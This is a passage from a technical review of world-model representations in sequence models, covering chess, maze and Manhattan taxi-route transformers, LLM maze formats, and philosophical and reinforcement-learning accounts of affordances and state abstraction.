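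These low shares show that misreading the board causes few of the errors, but the model may still use the board. It could have the right pieces in the right places and misapply the rules. The most common mistakes fit that explanation, since they include trying to move a piece that is blocked or can't answer a check. The share also depends on the probe's accuracy. A probe that read the true board without error would give a share of zero whether or not the model used that board.

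The evidence that the board representation does not affect the model's moves is therefore strong for the last layer but weak for the model as a whole. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the activations. A much more direct test would be to train "mine" and "yours" probes on the middle layers of their models, use them to remove pieces from the board representation there, and check whether the moves change. This would also show whether a model that often fails under attack uses its board representation only in familiar positions.

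### Scoring a board by the moves it allows

The tests described so far examine either the model's activations or its moves. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Tracking World States with Language Models*, 2025) instead ask a language model to write down the board after a list of moves, then score that board by the moves it allows. Counting wrong squares can be misleading, because a board missing only a king is more than 98 per cent correct but is not a valid chess position.

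Let $S$ be the true state and $\tilde S$ the predicted one. To compute the precision at depth $m$, a program plays $m$ random legal moves from the predicted state and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true one. Recall works the other way round:

$$p_m = P\big[\text{sequence from } \tilde S \text{ is legal from } S\big], \qquad r_m = P\big[\text{sequence from } S \text{ is legal from } \tilde S\big].$$

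If a share $p$ of the moves is legal from both states at each step, the precision over $m$ steps is $p^m$. This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, so simple sampling needs exponentially many sequences to estimate it reliably. Harang and colleagues reduce this to roughly quadratic growth by estimating the share that remains legal at each step and multiplying these shares.

They tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, on 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. At a depth of four, its average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Across all the games, the scores largely agreed with edit distance, which counts the characters that differ between the predicted and the true description of the board (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the agreement weakened as the games got longer. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt,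 and a model might track the position well enough to play but fail to write it out correctly. GPT-4o is old, so its results are weak evidence about current systems.

This metric is designed to ignore any error that leaves the legal continuations unchanged, so it measures the minimal state rather than the full state. It also misses some differences in the minimal state when it is computed with continuations of up to four moves. In the two games with the wandering kings, a model that got all the castling rights wrong would still score 1, because the shortest continuation that reveals the mistake has five moves.

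### Training models on the full state

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, remove this blind spot by checking every part of the state. Their benchmark contains 10 million Lichess games, with 75 labels for each position: 64 for the squares, one for whose turn it is, four for castling rights, two for en passant and four for two counters. One counter tracks the moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for draws. The other is the move number, which never affects what is legal. The labels leave out the earlier positions needed to claim a draw by repetition.

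The castling labels record each right even when castling is blocked, but the en passant labels are filled in only when the capture is legal, so they record an available move. Unlike the other chess models here, those in the benchmark are trained directly to predict these labels after every move, instead of the next move. Their results show what a network can represent when it is trained to predict the full state.

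Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three kinds of recurrent network, counting a prediction as correct only if all 75 labels were right. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer was correct for 74.4 per cent of positions in new human games, and the recurrent networks for 96.6 to 99.1 per cent. The difference almost disappeared in larger models. The next table gives results for the largest models, with 35 to 43 million parameters.

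| Model | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

The human results don't come from memorised positions. When Walker and Lyons excluded every position that also occurred in training, all four models were still correct at least 99.93 per cent of the time. A correct answer includes the castling rights, so a fairly small transformer can evidently keep track of rights that a player can't yet use. If a model trained on moves doesn't encode such rights, the training objective is a more likely reason than a lack of capacity.

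Random games are harder, mainly because they are much longer. They last 328 moves on average, compared with 69 for human games. Between moves 400 and 420, the transformer still gets 96 per cent of individual labels right, but it almost never gets all 75 right at once. Over the full-length random games, the components show where the errors lie:

| Model | All 64 squares | Turn, castling and en passant | Both counters |
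|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.25 | 97.53 | 84.85 |
| SLiCE | 84.97 | 98.34 | 84.77 |
| Mamba-3 | 92.08 | 99.26 | 86.99 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.44 | 99.93 | 65.92 |

Most of Gated DeltaNet's low score comes from errors on the counters. These errors don't affect which moves are legal, except where a counter brings about a draw. The high scores in the middle column may make all four models look better than they are. In random play the kings soon move and lose the right to castle, and few positions allow an en passant capture, so always answering "no rights and no capture" would often be correct. Walker and Lyons don't report how well that answer would score.

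## Maze and street-navigation models

In a maze, the full state is the whole graph of open connections, plus the current cell and the target. The set of legal moves contains only the open neighbours of the current cell.

Unlike mazes, which are new each time, Manhattan's streets are the same in every ride, so a street model can store the map in its weights. Its activations then need to hold only the current intersection and the destination. The legal moves are the compass directions in which streets leave that intersection, and many intersections have the same set of legal moves.

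### Reading a maze from one vector

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied two small transformers that they nicknamed hallway and jirpy. Hallway was trained on 3 million mazes without forks. Jirpy, the larger model, was trained on 5 million mazes with forks, in different sizes.

A separate linear probe for each side of every cell in jirpy's mazes predicted whether there was a wall. All the probes took as input the vector at the marker that opens the path. This marker is the last token of the prompt, so attention can gather information about the whole maze there. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate after the second of jirpy's 12 layers, but their accuracy declined in later layers.

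Guessing could account for some of that accuracy. A six-by-six maze has 144 cell sides, and the 24 on the outer edge are always walls. If the maze connects all 36 cells without loops, 35 of the 60 pairs of neighbouring cells have an open passage between them. Each passage counts as two sides, so guessing "wall" for the outer sides and "open" for the other 120 is right on 94 sides, or 65 per cent. Probes with an overall accuracy of exactly 90 per cent that got every outer side right would be right on 88 per cent of the inner sides, which means misreading about seven of the 60 possible passages.

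Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not report results for the same probes on an untrained network, where they might well score above 65 per cent. Each cell's token appears in the list of connections once for every passage it has, so even an average of the prompt's vectors shows how many exits each cell has. A corner cell with two exits, for example, must be open on both of its inner sides. The probes probably found more than can be worked out from these counts, but it is hard to say how much without testing an untrained network.

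They did not edit the decoded maze either, so the evidence that jirpy uses it is indirect. The maze became decodable during the same periods of training when the model's performance improved fastest. Some models in a larger set solved mazes well without a linearly decodable maze, but the very best had one.

### Adjacency heads

The same study found an attention head in the hallway model that picks out legal moves. At each step of the path, this *adjacency head* attends overwhelmingly to cells one open step from the current cell and mostly ignores neighbours behind a wall. However, the probes found no clear linear representation of the maze in this model.

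Hallway's training explains the difference. In a maze without forks, the next cell is always the open neighbour that the path has not visited yet, so knowing the legal moves is nearly enough to predict the path. The exception is the first step, where two directions may be open. On six-by-six mazes without forks, hallway predicted 97.3 per cent of randomly chosen steps before the end correctly, but only 71.5 per cent of first choices.

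Jirpy represents both the maze layout and the legal next moves. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer to the last one to read each layer's prediction for the next cell. From the second layer on, open neighbours received more probability than neighbours behind walls, and the gap grew in later layers. The second layer was also where the maze was easiest to decode. Jirpy seems to gather the layout in early layers and narrow it down to the next cell in later ones. It needs the layout to choose a path at forks and the open neighbours to take a legal step.

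The model jirpy is better at reaching the target than at respecting walls. On six-by-six mazes with forks and no loops, it reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time, but only 84.0 per cent of its paths respected the walls. On seven-by-seven mazes, which were larger than the fully connected mazes it had trained on, it still reached the target 98.4 per cent of the time, but the share of legal paths fell to 29.7 per cent. A model that encoded mainly the legal moves should instead follow open passages but fail to reach the target.

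### One connection at each semicolon

Spies and colleagues traced how two later maze models, Stan and Terry, process the maze layout. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6 per cent of mazes and Terry solves 94.3 per cent. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the sequence. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into attention.

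In the prompt, each connection is two cells joined by an arrow and followed by a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon back to the two cells, so the vector at the semicolon can represent the whole connection. Stan's three heads split the cells as if the grid were coloured like a chessboard. One head copies cells of one colour, and the other two mostly copy cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the heads copy both cells of a connection.

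A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the first layer found matching features. In Terry, a single feature represents each connection. In Stan, two features represent each connection, one specific to it and one active for connections in general. To check that the heads write these features, Spies and colleagues replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without that connection. The connection's feature changed, mostly when they replaced the output of heads that had copied the connection's cells.

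The features cover every connection in the maze, including those far from the path. This is almost unavoidable because the prompt lists the connections before the start and target, and tokens can't attend to later ones. When the model processes a semicolon, it has no information yet about which connections will matter, so it has to keep them all. The result is a full-state representation of the layout, spread over about 30 vectors that each hold about the same information as the four tokens they summarise.

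Editing the features can change the path. To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen, then checked whether the model solved the altered maze. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only those in which the model had solved the original maze.

They report that adding connections worked better than removing them, and suggest that the models rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. The results for Stan can't support this. Adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing one never did, but the removal tests started from mazes with one more connection than Stan had seen in training. This made the prompts too long for Stan's learned position vectors, so Stan failed even before the edits.

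The comparison therefore depends on Terry, and the two edits are unequal there too. Adding puts a strong signal at dozens of positions, while removing erases one weaker signal at a single position. The names of the two cells also remain in the prompt, where later layers can still read them and could undo the removal, as the Othello network restored discs that researchers had edited. The asymmetry may come from the edits rather than from how the model uses its map.

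Stan's 35 per cent is still good evidence that the features matter. Stan can't solve a maze when the extra connection appears in the prompt, but it sometimes takes the same connection when only the feature is present. The path must then come from the feature, since the connection isn't in the tokens.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each link has one of eight compass labels, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. They took pickup and dropoff points from real taxi records, but generated the routes between them as shortest paths, as shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances (to imitate traffic), or as random walks. The table gives results for the best model for each kind of route, with compression and distinction measured as in the Othello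 tests.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top choice is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the present intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
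| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% random detours | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. For pairs of places not in its training data, the shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. But replacing one turn in a hundred with a random legal one made nearly a third of its routes fail.

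A taxi on a shortest path never turns back or circles a block, so training on shortest paths does little to teach the model which of these turns are legal. After a detour, the model has to continue from a position that no shortest path would have reached. Models trained on championship Othello and human chess games also did badly after random moves, probably for a similar reason.

The random-walk model performed much better, but only 51 per cent of its routes were valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

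They also drew the map that the models' routes imply. They sampled 6,400 pairs of places, let the model produce a route for each, and traced the routes on a blank map. Their algorithm drew the real street whenever a turn matched one and otherwise added an imaginary one, choosing the endpoint that kept the rest of the route legal for longest. The map for the random-walk model contained streets running in directions that contradict their labels and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges.

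For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes by relabelling single turns, so that routes went wrong as often as the model's did. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so random errors alone did not explain the disorder in the model's map. They concluded that the model's implicit map is incoherent.

### How legal turns can produce a tangled map

Even with a tiny error rate, many long routes will contain an illegal turn. If 99.85 per cent of turns are legal, about 8.6 per cent of 60-turn rides contain at least one illegal turn. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a similar figure for the random-walk model, with 8.5 per cent of rides leaving the street network on the kind of routes used to draw the map. Among 6,400 routes, that is more than 500 rides, each of which can cause the algorithm to add a street that doesn't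 exist. A few hundred false streets make a map look chaotic even if almost all of the model's turns are legal.

The algorithm also counts every illegal turn as evidence of a false street, so the map it draws can't separate errors about the streets from errors about the current position. A driver with a perfect map would still try to turn where she can't if she thought she was three blocks north of her actual position.

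This may explain why the comparison map looked better. A relabelled turn doesn't change the rest of the route, so the algorithm can usually account for it by adding one short, wrongly labelled street. If the model tracks its position incorrectly, its next turns may fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm then has to add a longer street to reach that part.

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map inside the same 48-layer random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the residual-stream vectors from many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction for that intersection. To locate the taxi in a new ride, they chose the intersection whose average was nearest to the current vector. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection 99.7 per cent of the time.

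A model could encode the taxi's position without encoding the streets, so the streets were tested separately. For each of the eight compass directions, a linear probe was trained on the vectors from ordinary rides to predict which intersection a move in that direction would reach. On starting points left out of training, the probes picked the correct one of 4,516 intersections 89.2 per cent of the time, including for turns the taxi did not take. With shuffled answers, the accuracy was 0.03 per cent. The set of legal turns can't account for this result, because it doesn't include where any of them leads.

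They also edited the model's representation of the taxi's position. In each of 200 tests, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and they replaced the position vector with that of another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. The model chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It chose that turn in 8 per cent of cases when they used the vector of a random intersection instead, and never without an edit. A stricter control would use a distant intersection with the same legal turns as the intended one, to check that the effect comes from the position itself and not from the legal turns.

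Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model carries its position forward or recounts all the turns at every step. They removed the position information from the vectors at all earlier steps and left the current step unchanged. On rides of 27 to 34 turns, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they kept the position information from the last six steps, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. Removing the information about which turns the taxi had taken had little effect. This model therefore carries its position forward and corrects it using several recent estimates.

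Staying on the streets and reaching the destination depend on different parts of the activations. A two-dimensional plane in the residual stream encodes the compass bearing of the destination. Removing this plane left at least 99.5 per cent of turns legal, but on the longest rides tested, it reduced the share that reached the destination from 94 to 23 per cent.

### Where the random-walk model loses its place

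The model makes illegal turns despite its good map, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to overlap in how it represents intersections. The directions that represent 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. The true intersection usually has by far the strongest signal. When that signal weakens and the background noise grows, another intersection's signal can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there.

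This happens mainly in situations that are almost absent from the training data. In ordinary training rides, the destination is typically nine turns from the start, compared with 32 in the rides used to draw the map. In some states, the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. These states make up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of these test rides, but 57 per cent of the illegal turns occur in them. Forced detours have a similar effect, since the least likely turn usually leads away from the destination.

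Their explanation also changes the meaning of the compression score. A pair of routes fails if there is a single disagreement, and 30 continuations of 83 turns give about 2,500 chances for one. If each turn had an independent 0.03 per cent chance of failing, about half of the pairs would fail. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed, the model's vectors gave the correct shared intersection for both routes. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

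So a compression score of 0.50 means that the model can't reliably continue a long ride from the same place, not that it fails to recognise that place half the time. Vafa and colleagues required this ability when they defined recovering a world model by the sequences a model allows. The two studies agree on the model's behaviour and disagree mainly on whether its mistakes come from the map.

In a final test, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction of the true intersection after every turn. Among the rides used to draw the map, the share with no illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent in their run, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Most of the illegal turns therefore occur because the model loses track of its location, though the correction closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score in compression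 and a quarter in detours. The correction acts at a single layer, so a better one might do more, but some of these failures may have another cause.

Longer training may also help. Vafa and colleagues trained each model for only one pass through its data. Teoh and colleagues found that performance had generally not levelled off after one pass, and trained for six. They also tested only pairs of places within 50 turns of each other, so that failures at very long-range planning would not look like errors in the map.

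### Intersections with the same legal turns

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their legal turns into 104 groups averaging about 43 intersections each. The directions for intersections in the same group overlap more than directions in general, with average cosine similarities of 0.234 and 0.073. Grouping the directions by similarity also produces groups that match the legal-turn groups much better than they match the parts of the city. The researchers call this arrangement *affordance packing*.

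They report that 91 per cent of directions are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. This overstates the effect because each average includes the direction being tested, so a direction alone in its group would always count as a match. A fairer measure is how often the most similar intersection has the same legal turns. This happens in 61 per cent of cases, still far more than chance would give with so many groups.

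Affordance packing makes many mistakes harmless. If the model briefly confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next turn is still legal, and the estimates from earlier steps can then correct the error. Affordance packing could also lead a model that encodes the full state to treat intersections with the same exits alike on a new task, as in the two-feature example for Othello.

The legal turns also came first in training. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller random-walk model and found that it represented the legal turns and the bearing of the destination well before it could reliably tell intersections apart. Its representations of intersections with the same exits were closest together early in training and spread apart later. They studied only one training run, but this is the order to expect if learning the legal turns reduces the loss fastest and knowing the exact position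 helps with the remaining predictions.

The models trained on shortest paths appear to have very different internal representations. The table shows the percentage of the map that the same methods could decode.

| Readout | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified in at least 90% of visits | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 |
| Correct next intersection for each legal turn | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 |
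| Intersections with exactly the right set of legal turns | 18.1 | 22.3 | 99.4 |

All three models represent the bearing of the destination, but these methods recover a map well only from the random-walk model. The low figures for the other two probably understate what they encode. Linear probes trained by Vafa and colleagues identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in both, so both encode position in some form, even if the nearest-average method doesn't recover it well. A bearing alone would also be a poor guide to the exact shortest path through an irregular street network. These models must encode a good deal about routes, but not in a way that gives them every legal turn from every intersection.

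Changing the training objective can somewhat improve the map a model learns. With random walks and a smaller network, next-latent prediction raised the share of correct next intersections from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. For shortest paths, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from a method that combines multi-token prediction with an adjustment to the model's internal vectors.

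### Mazes as lists and as grids

General-purpose language models are not trained on just one maze format, so researchers can give them the same maze in different forms. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a list of connections, like those in the maze studies above, with a grid of characters in which a hash sign marks a wall and a dot marks an open square. Both contain the complete maze. The model can find the legal moves from a cell in the list by looking for the cell's coordinates, but in the grid it has to work them out from the surrounding characters.

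They tested four models from the 2025 generation on 50 mazes of each size, with the start and target in opposite corners. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved without worked examples in the prompt, with either a plain request or an instruction to reason step by step first.

| Model and prompt | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 7×7, list | 7×7, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 8 | 34 | 6 | 16 |
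| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 32 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini, step by step | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, plain | 14 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, step by step | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 |

Three of the four models do much better with lists than with the grid, but only when they reason step by step. With a plain request, Gemini does better with the grid. GPT-5 mini does not do clearly better with either format under either prompt. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on particular representations and lack a robust spatial model of the maze.

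A more specific explanation that fits the pattern is that a model writing out its reasoning can search a list mechanically, by finding the current cell, noting its neighbours and repeating. Gemini did write out such searches when the researchers asked about distances in listed mazes. The written text then records the explored cells, so the model needs little more than the legal moves from one cell at a time. Neighbours are harder to look up in a grid, and all four models did about equally badly on grids with step-by-step prompts. This suggests a shared difficulty, such as turning rows of characters into coordinates.

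The scoring may also have marked some correct answers wrong. The mazes contained loops, so two paths could be equally short, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference path exactly. This affects both formats, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

Li, Zhu and colleagues examined only the models' answers, and they note that a model might encode the layout without using it consistently. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do with a grid. The scores do show that a model's success with one description of a maze is weak evidence that it represents the layout in a way that would work equally well with another description.

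## What each answer implies about pragmatic world models

A *pragmatic world model* is an internal representation that keeps the distinctions a system needs for its task and may drop the rest. A *detached representation* records how things are in a form that can serve many purposes, including ones unrelated to the system's current task. An Othello model that mainly encodes legal moves seems to have a pragmatic world model, while one that encodes every disc seems closer to having a detached representation. But philosophers and psychologists define the distinction differently, so whether encoding the legal moves counts as pragmatic or detached depends on the definition used.

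### Representations for action

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1977), the psychologist James Gibson defines an affordance as something that an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. Knee height differs between an adult and a toddler, so the affordance depends on the animal as well as the surface, but it doesn't depend on whether the animal wants to sit. Legal moves fit this description well. The same board offers Black and White different moves, and it offers bad moves as well as good ones. But Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances directly, without building an internal picture of their surroundings. His theory rules out both detached representations and an internal list of legal moves.

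In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the philosopher Ruth Millikan describes a type of internal representation that represents a fact and directs behaviour at the same time. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. A purely descriptive representation demands more of an animal, which must combine it with a goal before acting on it. The move scores in Othello-GPT's last layer resemble the bee's dance because they are high for legal moves and directly determine the output. The model's representation of the colour of square D4 is closer to a pure description, since it favours no move until later neurons combine it with information about other squares.

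Andy Clark's *Being There* (1997) uses the term *action-oriented* for representations that both describe the world and prescribe possible actions. One of his examples is a robot that stores landmarks as combinations of its own movements and sensor readings, so it can steer by its map without a separate planner. Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", a format that suits choosing a move better than "black" and "white". It encodes every disc, including those that no move depends on, so its representation is action-oriented in format but contains more than the next action requires.

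Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), asks how many behaviours a representation can guide. A cockroach that flees from a puff of air has one cue and one response. A *decoupled* representation tracks some feature of the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour, so the animal can use it in many ways. A network could store the colour of square 4 on the one-row board P, which affects no legal move, without ever using it, so finding that colour in the network would be weak evidence of a decoupled representation. Better evidence would be a single stored board that guides several kinds of output, such as legal moves and, after fine-tuning, disc counts. A set of legal moves has far fewer uses, although a player could also use it to count the options in a position.

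*Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) classifies representations by what they stand for. A *cued* representation stands for something in the current situation, as when an animal categorises an object as food and acts differently towards it. A *detached* representation stands for something that is neither present nor triggered by a recent situation. *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* (Brinck and Gärdenfors) calls a coherent system of detached representations an *inner world*, which an agent can use to think about what would happen if things were different.

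By this test, the legal moves and the full board are both cued. Both concern the current position, and the moves the network has just read trigger them. A detached representation would have to represent a different board, such as the one that would exist if White had played elsewhere three moves ago. The street model trained on random walks comes closest, because its activations contain information about where turns would lead even if the taxi doesn't take them. However, the taxi's present location still triggers that information.

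Whether a model encodes the legal moves or the full state therefore has little to do with detachment in Gärdenfors's sense. It matters more for Sterelny's question, because a model can use a full board for many more purposes than a list of legal moves.

### Levels of state abstraction

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, lets us say more precisely what a representation can drop. Let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking $a$ in $s$. A *state abstraction* $\psi$ sorts states into groups.

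As Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, researchers rank abstractions by what they preserve. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, use three levels, each of which allows coarser groups than the last:

- An abstraction *preserves the dynamics* if, whenever $\psi(s_1) = \psi(s_2)$, every action earns the same reward in both states and is equally likely to lead to each group $x$:

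$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in x} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in x} T(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

- It *preserves action values* if $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. Two positions in which every move wins can then share a group even if the moves lead to quite different boards.
- It *preserves the best action* if the same action is best in both states.

The five-position walk shows how these levels compare with grouping by legal moves. Suppose the walker's goal is to reach position 3 and stay there. It loses one point for each step that ends anywhere else and an extra point for each illegal step, which leaves it in place.

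| What the grouping preserves | Groups of positions |
|---|---|
| Dynamics and rewards | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |
| Action values | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |
| Best action | {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} |
| Legal moves | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5} |

Grouping by legal moves matches none of the three levels. It merges positions 2, 3 and 4, where the best moves are right, stay and left respectively. It also separates position 1 from position 2, although moving right is best in both. A walker who knew only the legal moves could tell when they were at an end of the line, but not what to do at positions 2, 3 and 4.

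This result depends on the reward. If a system earns points only for predicting the legal moves, as a network trained on random games does, the best output at each turn is the set of legal moves, so grouping by legal moves preserves exactly the best action. If instead each legal move earns a point and an illegal one ends the game, the coarsest abstraction that preserves the dynamics is the minimal state, which separates P from Q but not from R.

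Li, Cao and Cheung use this to question the Othello probes. They argue that most of an Othello board can be worked out from its legal moves, so a successful board probe may show only that the network represents what its immediate task requires. But they don't measure how much of the board can be worked out this way, and the best Othello probes also recover many discs that no current move depends on.

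Chittepu and colleagues set a looser standard than any of the three levels. They look for the smallest summary of the past that lets a fixed language-model agent keep its success rate, even if it then acts differently. An automatic search wrote short programs to update this summary after each step of text-based household and science tasks. The summaries reduced the model's input by up to 71 per cent on the household tasks and 57 per cent on the science tasks. The average success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there was no clear difference. But these agents receive a new observation after every action, which can replace some of what the summary has dropped, whereas an Othello model receives only the moves.

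### What language models encode when they plan

Li, Cao and Cheung also tested which levels of abstraction language models encode. In their main task, the model reads a description of a row of containers, the objects in them, the agent's location and a desired arrangement. It must then write a plan in which the agent moves, picks up objects and puts them down. Full plans take two to six actions. Unlike most board games, this task makes it easy to separate the facts that matter at different levels of abstraction. For example, the containers' names don't affect what any action does.

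Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the success rate of Llama 2 13B from 3.1 to 88.3 per cent, and the share of its output that obeyed the rules from 62.4 to 96.5 per cent. The researchers then trained two-layer probes on the vector from which the model predicts its next action. In the table, a score of 0 means a probe did no better than guessing from how common each answer is, and 100 means it was perfect. The second column gives the coarsest level that still requires each fact.

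| Fact about the situation | Coarsest level that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | Full state | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| Objects in each container now | Dynamics | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Agent's location | Action values | 16.8 | 97.5 |
| Objects the agent is holding | Action values | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Objects within reach | Action values | 44.0 | 90.9 |
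| Containers still to visit | Action values | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Next object to handle | Best action | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| Where that object is, relative to the agent | Best action | 17.5 | 91.7 |

After fine-tuning, most of the facts needed to choose good actions were much easier to read, but the contents of the containers remained almost unreadable. In Llama 3 8B, the average score was 28.5 for the full state, 30.6 for the dynamics, 73.0 for action values and 87.8 for the best action. The full-state average would be only about 14.5 without the agent's location, which also matters for action values.

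The evidence fits legality less well. An agent can put down only what it is holding, and Li, Cao and Cheung count the objects it holds among the facts that the models represent. Their own results don't support this, because the score for those objects is low and hardly changes with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still obeys the rules almost all the time, so another part of the network may compute what the agent is holding, or the model may represent it in a form that the probe misses.

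The models still encoded the containers' contents in other vectors. Probes on the vectors where the prompt mentions an object recovered its location with a score of 95.7. For objects within reach, probes on those vectors alone scored only 42.5, but adding the vector for the next action raised the score to 92.1. The model thus seems to keep general facts at earlier positions and combine them at the latest one into the information needed for the next action. The maze models similarly spread the layout over many vectors. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the vector that determines the next action, but weaker evidence about the whole network. It also included no interventions, so it doesn't show which facts the models use.

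Changing the task altered what the vector contained. In one variant, the agent also had to paint objects. After the model was fine-tuned on this variant, a probe could partly recover which colours a nearby object still lacked, with a score of 37.7, compared with 0 for a model trained on the original task. The score for each object's actual colour was still only 1.9.

In another variant, the researchers added random legal moves to the training plans. The average score for the full state fell slightly, from 28.5 to 25.5, although random data seems to encourage a more general representation in Othello and street models. A likely reason for the difference is that the prompt describes every object's starting location, so the model can look it up when needed, whereas an Othello model has to compute each disc's colour from the moves.

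### Affordances as achieved intents

Researchers use "affordance" in different ways. Harang and colleagues use "state affordances" for the legal moves that a chess position allows later in the game. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) instead defines affordances by whether an action achieves its intended result. For example, "pick up the block" is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, because the robot ends up holding it. It isn't an affordance when the hand is across the room, because the robot can still perform the action but closes its hand on air.

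Formally, let $P_I(\tau \mid s,o)$ be the intended probability of each course of events $\tau$ when the agent takes action $o$ in state $s$, and let $P(\tau \mid s,o)$ be the true one. The action is an affordance if the distance between the two is at most some tolerance $\zeta$:

$$d\big(P_I(\tau \mid s,o),\, P(\tau \mid s,o)\big) \le \zeta.$$

This definition can distinguish positions with identical legal moves. Suppose X plays square 1 intending to leave O without a reply. The move succeeds in P and R but not in Q. If X instead intends to flip three discs, the move succeeds only in P. A network that represented affordances in this sense would need to encode more than the set of legal moves, and how much more would depend on the intents.

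Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that reliably achieves many such intents must encode a *partial world model*, which predicts the results of the actions it affords but not necessarily of others. Their theorem concerns an agent that receives tasks made up of at most $n$ actions, outcomes or goals. The chance that it falls more than $\zeta$ short of the best possible success rate on a task is below $\delta$. One can then recover an estimate $\hat P$ of the true transition probabilities from the agent's choices, with an error bound of

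$$\Pr\big(|\hat P - P| \ge \phi + \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\rho^{\,n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

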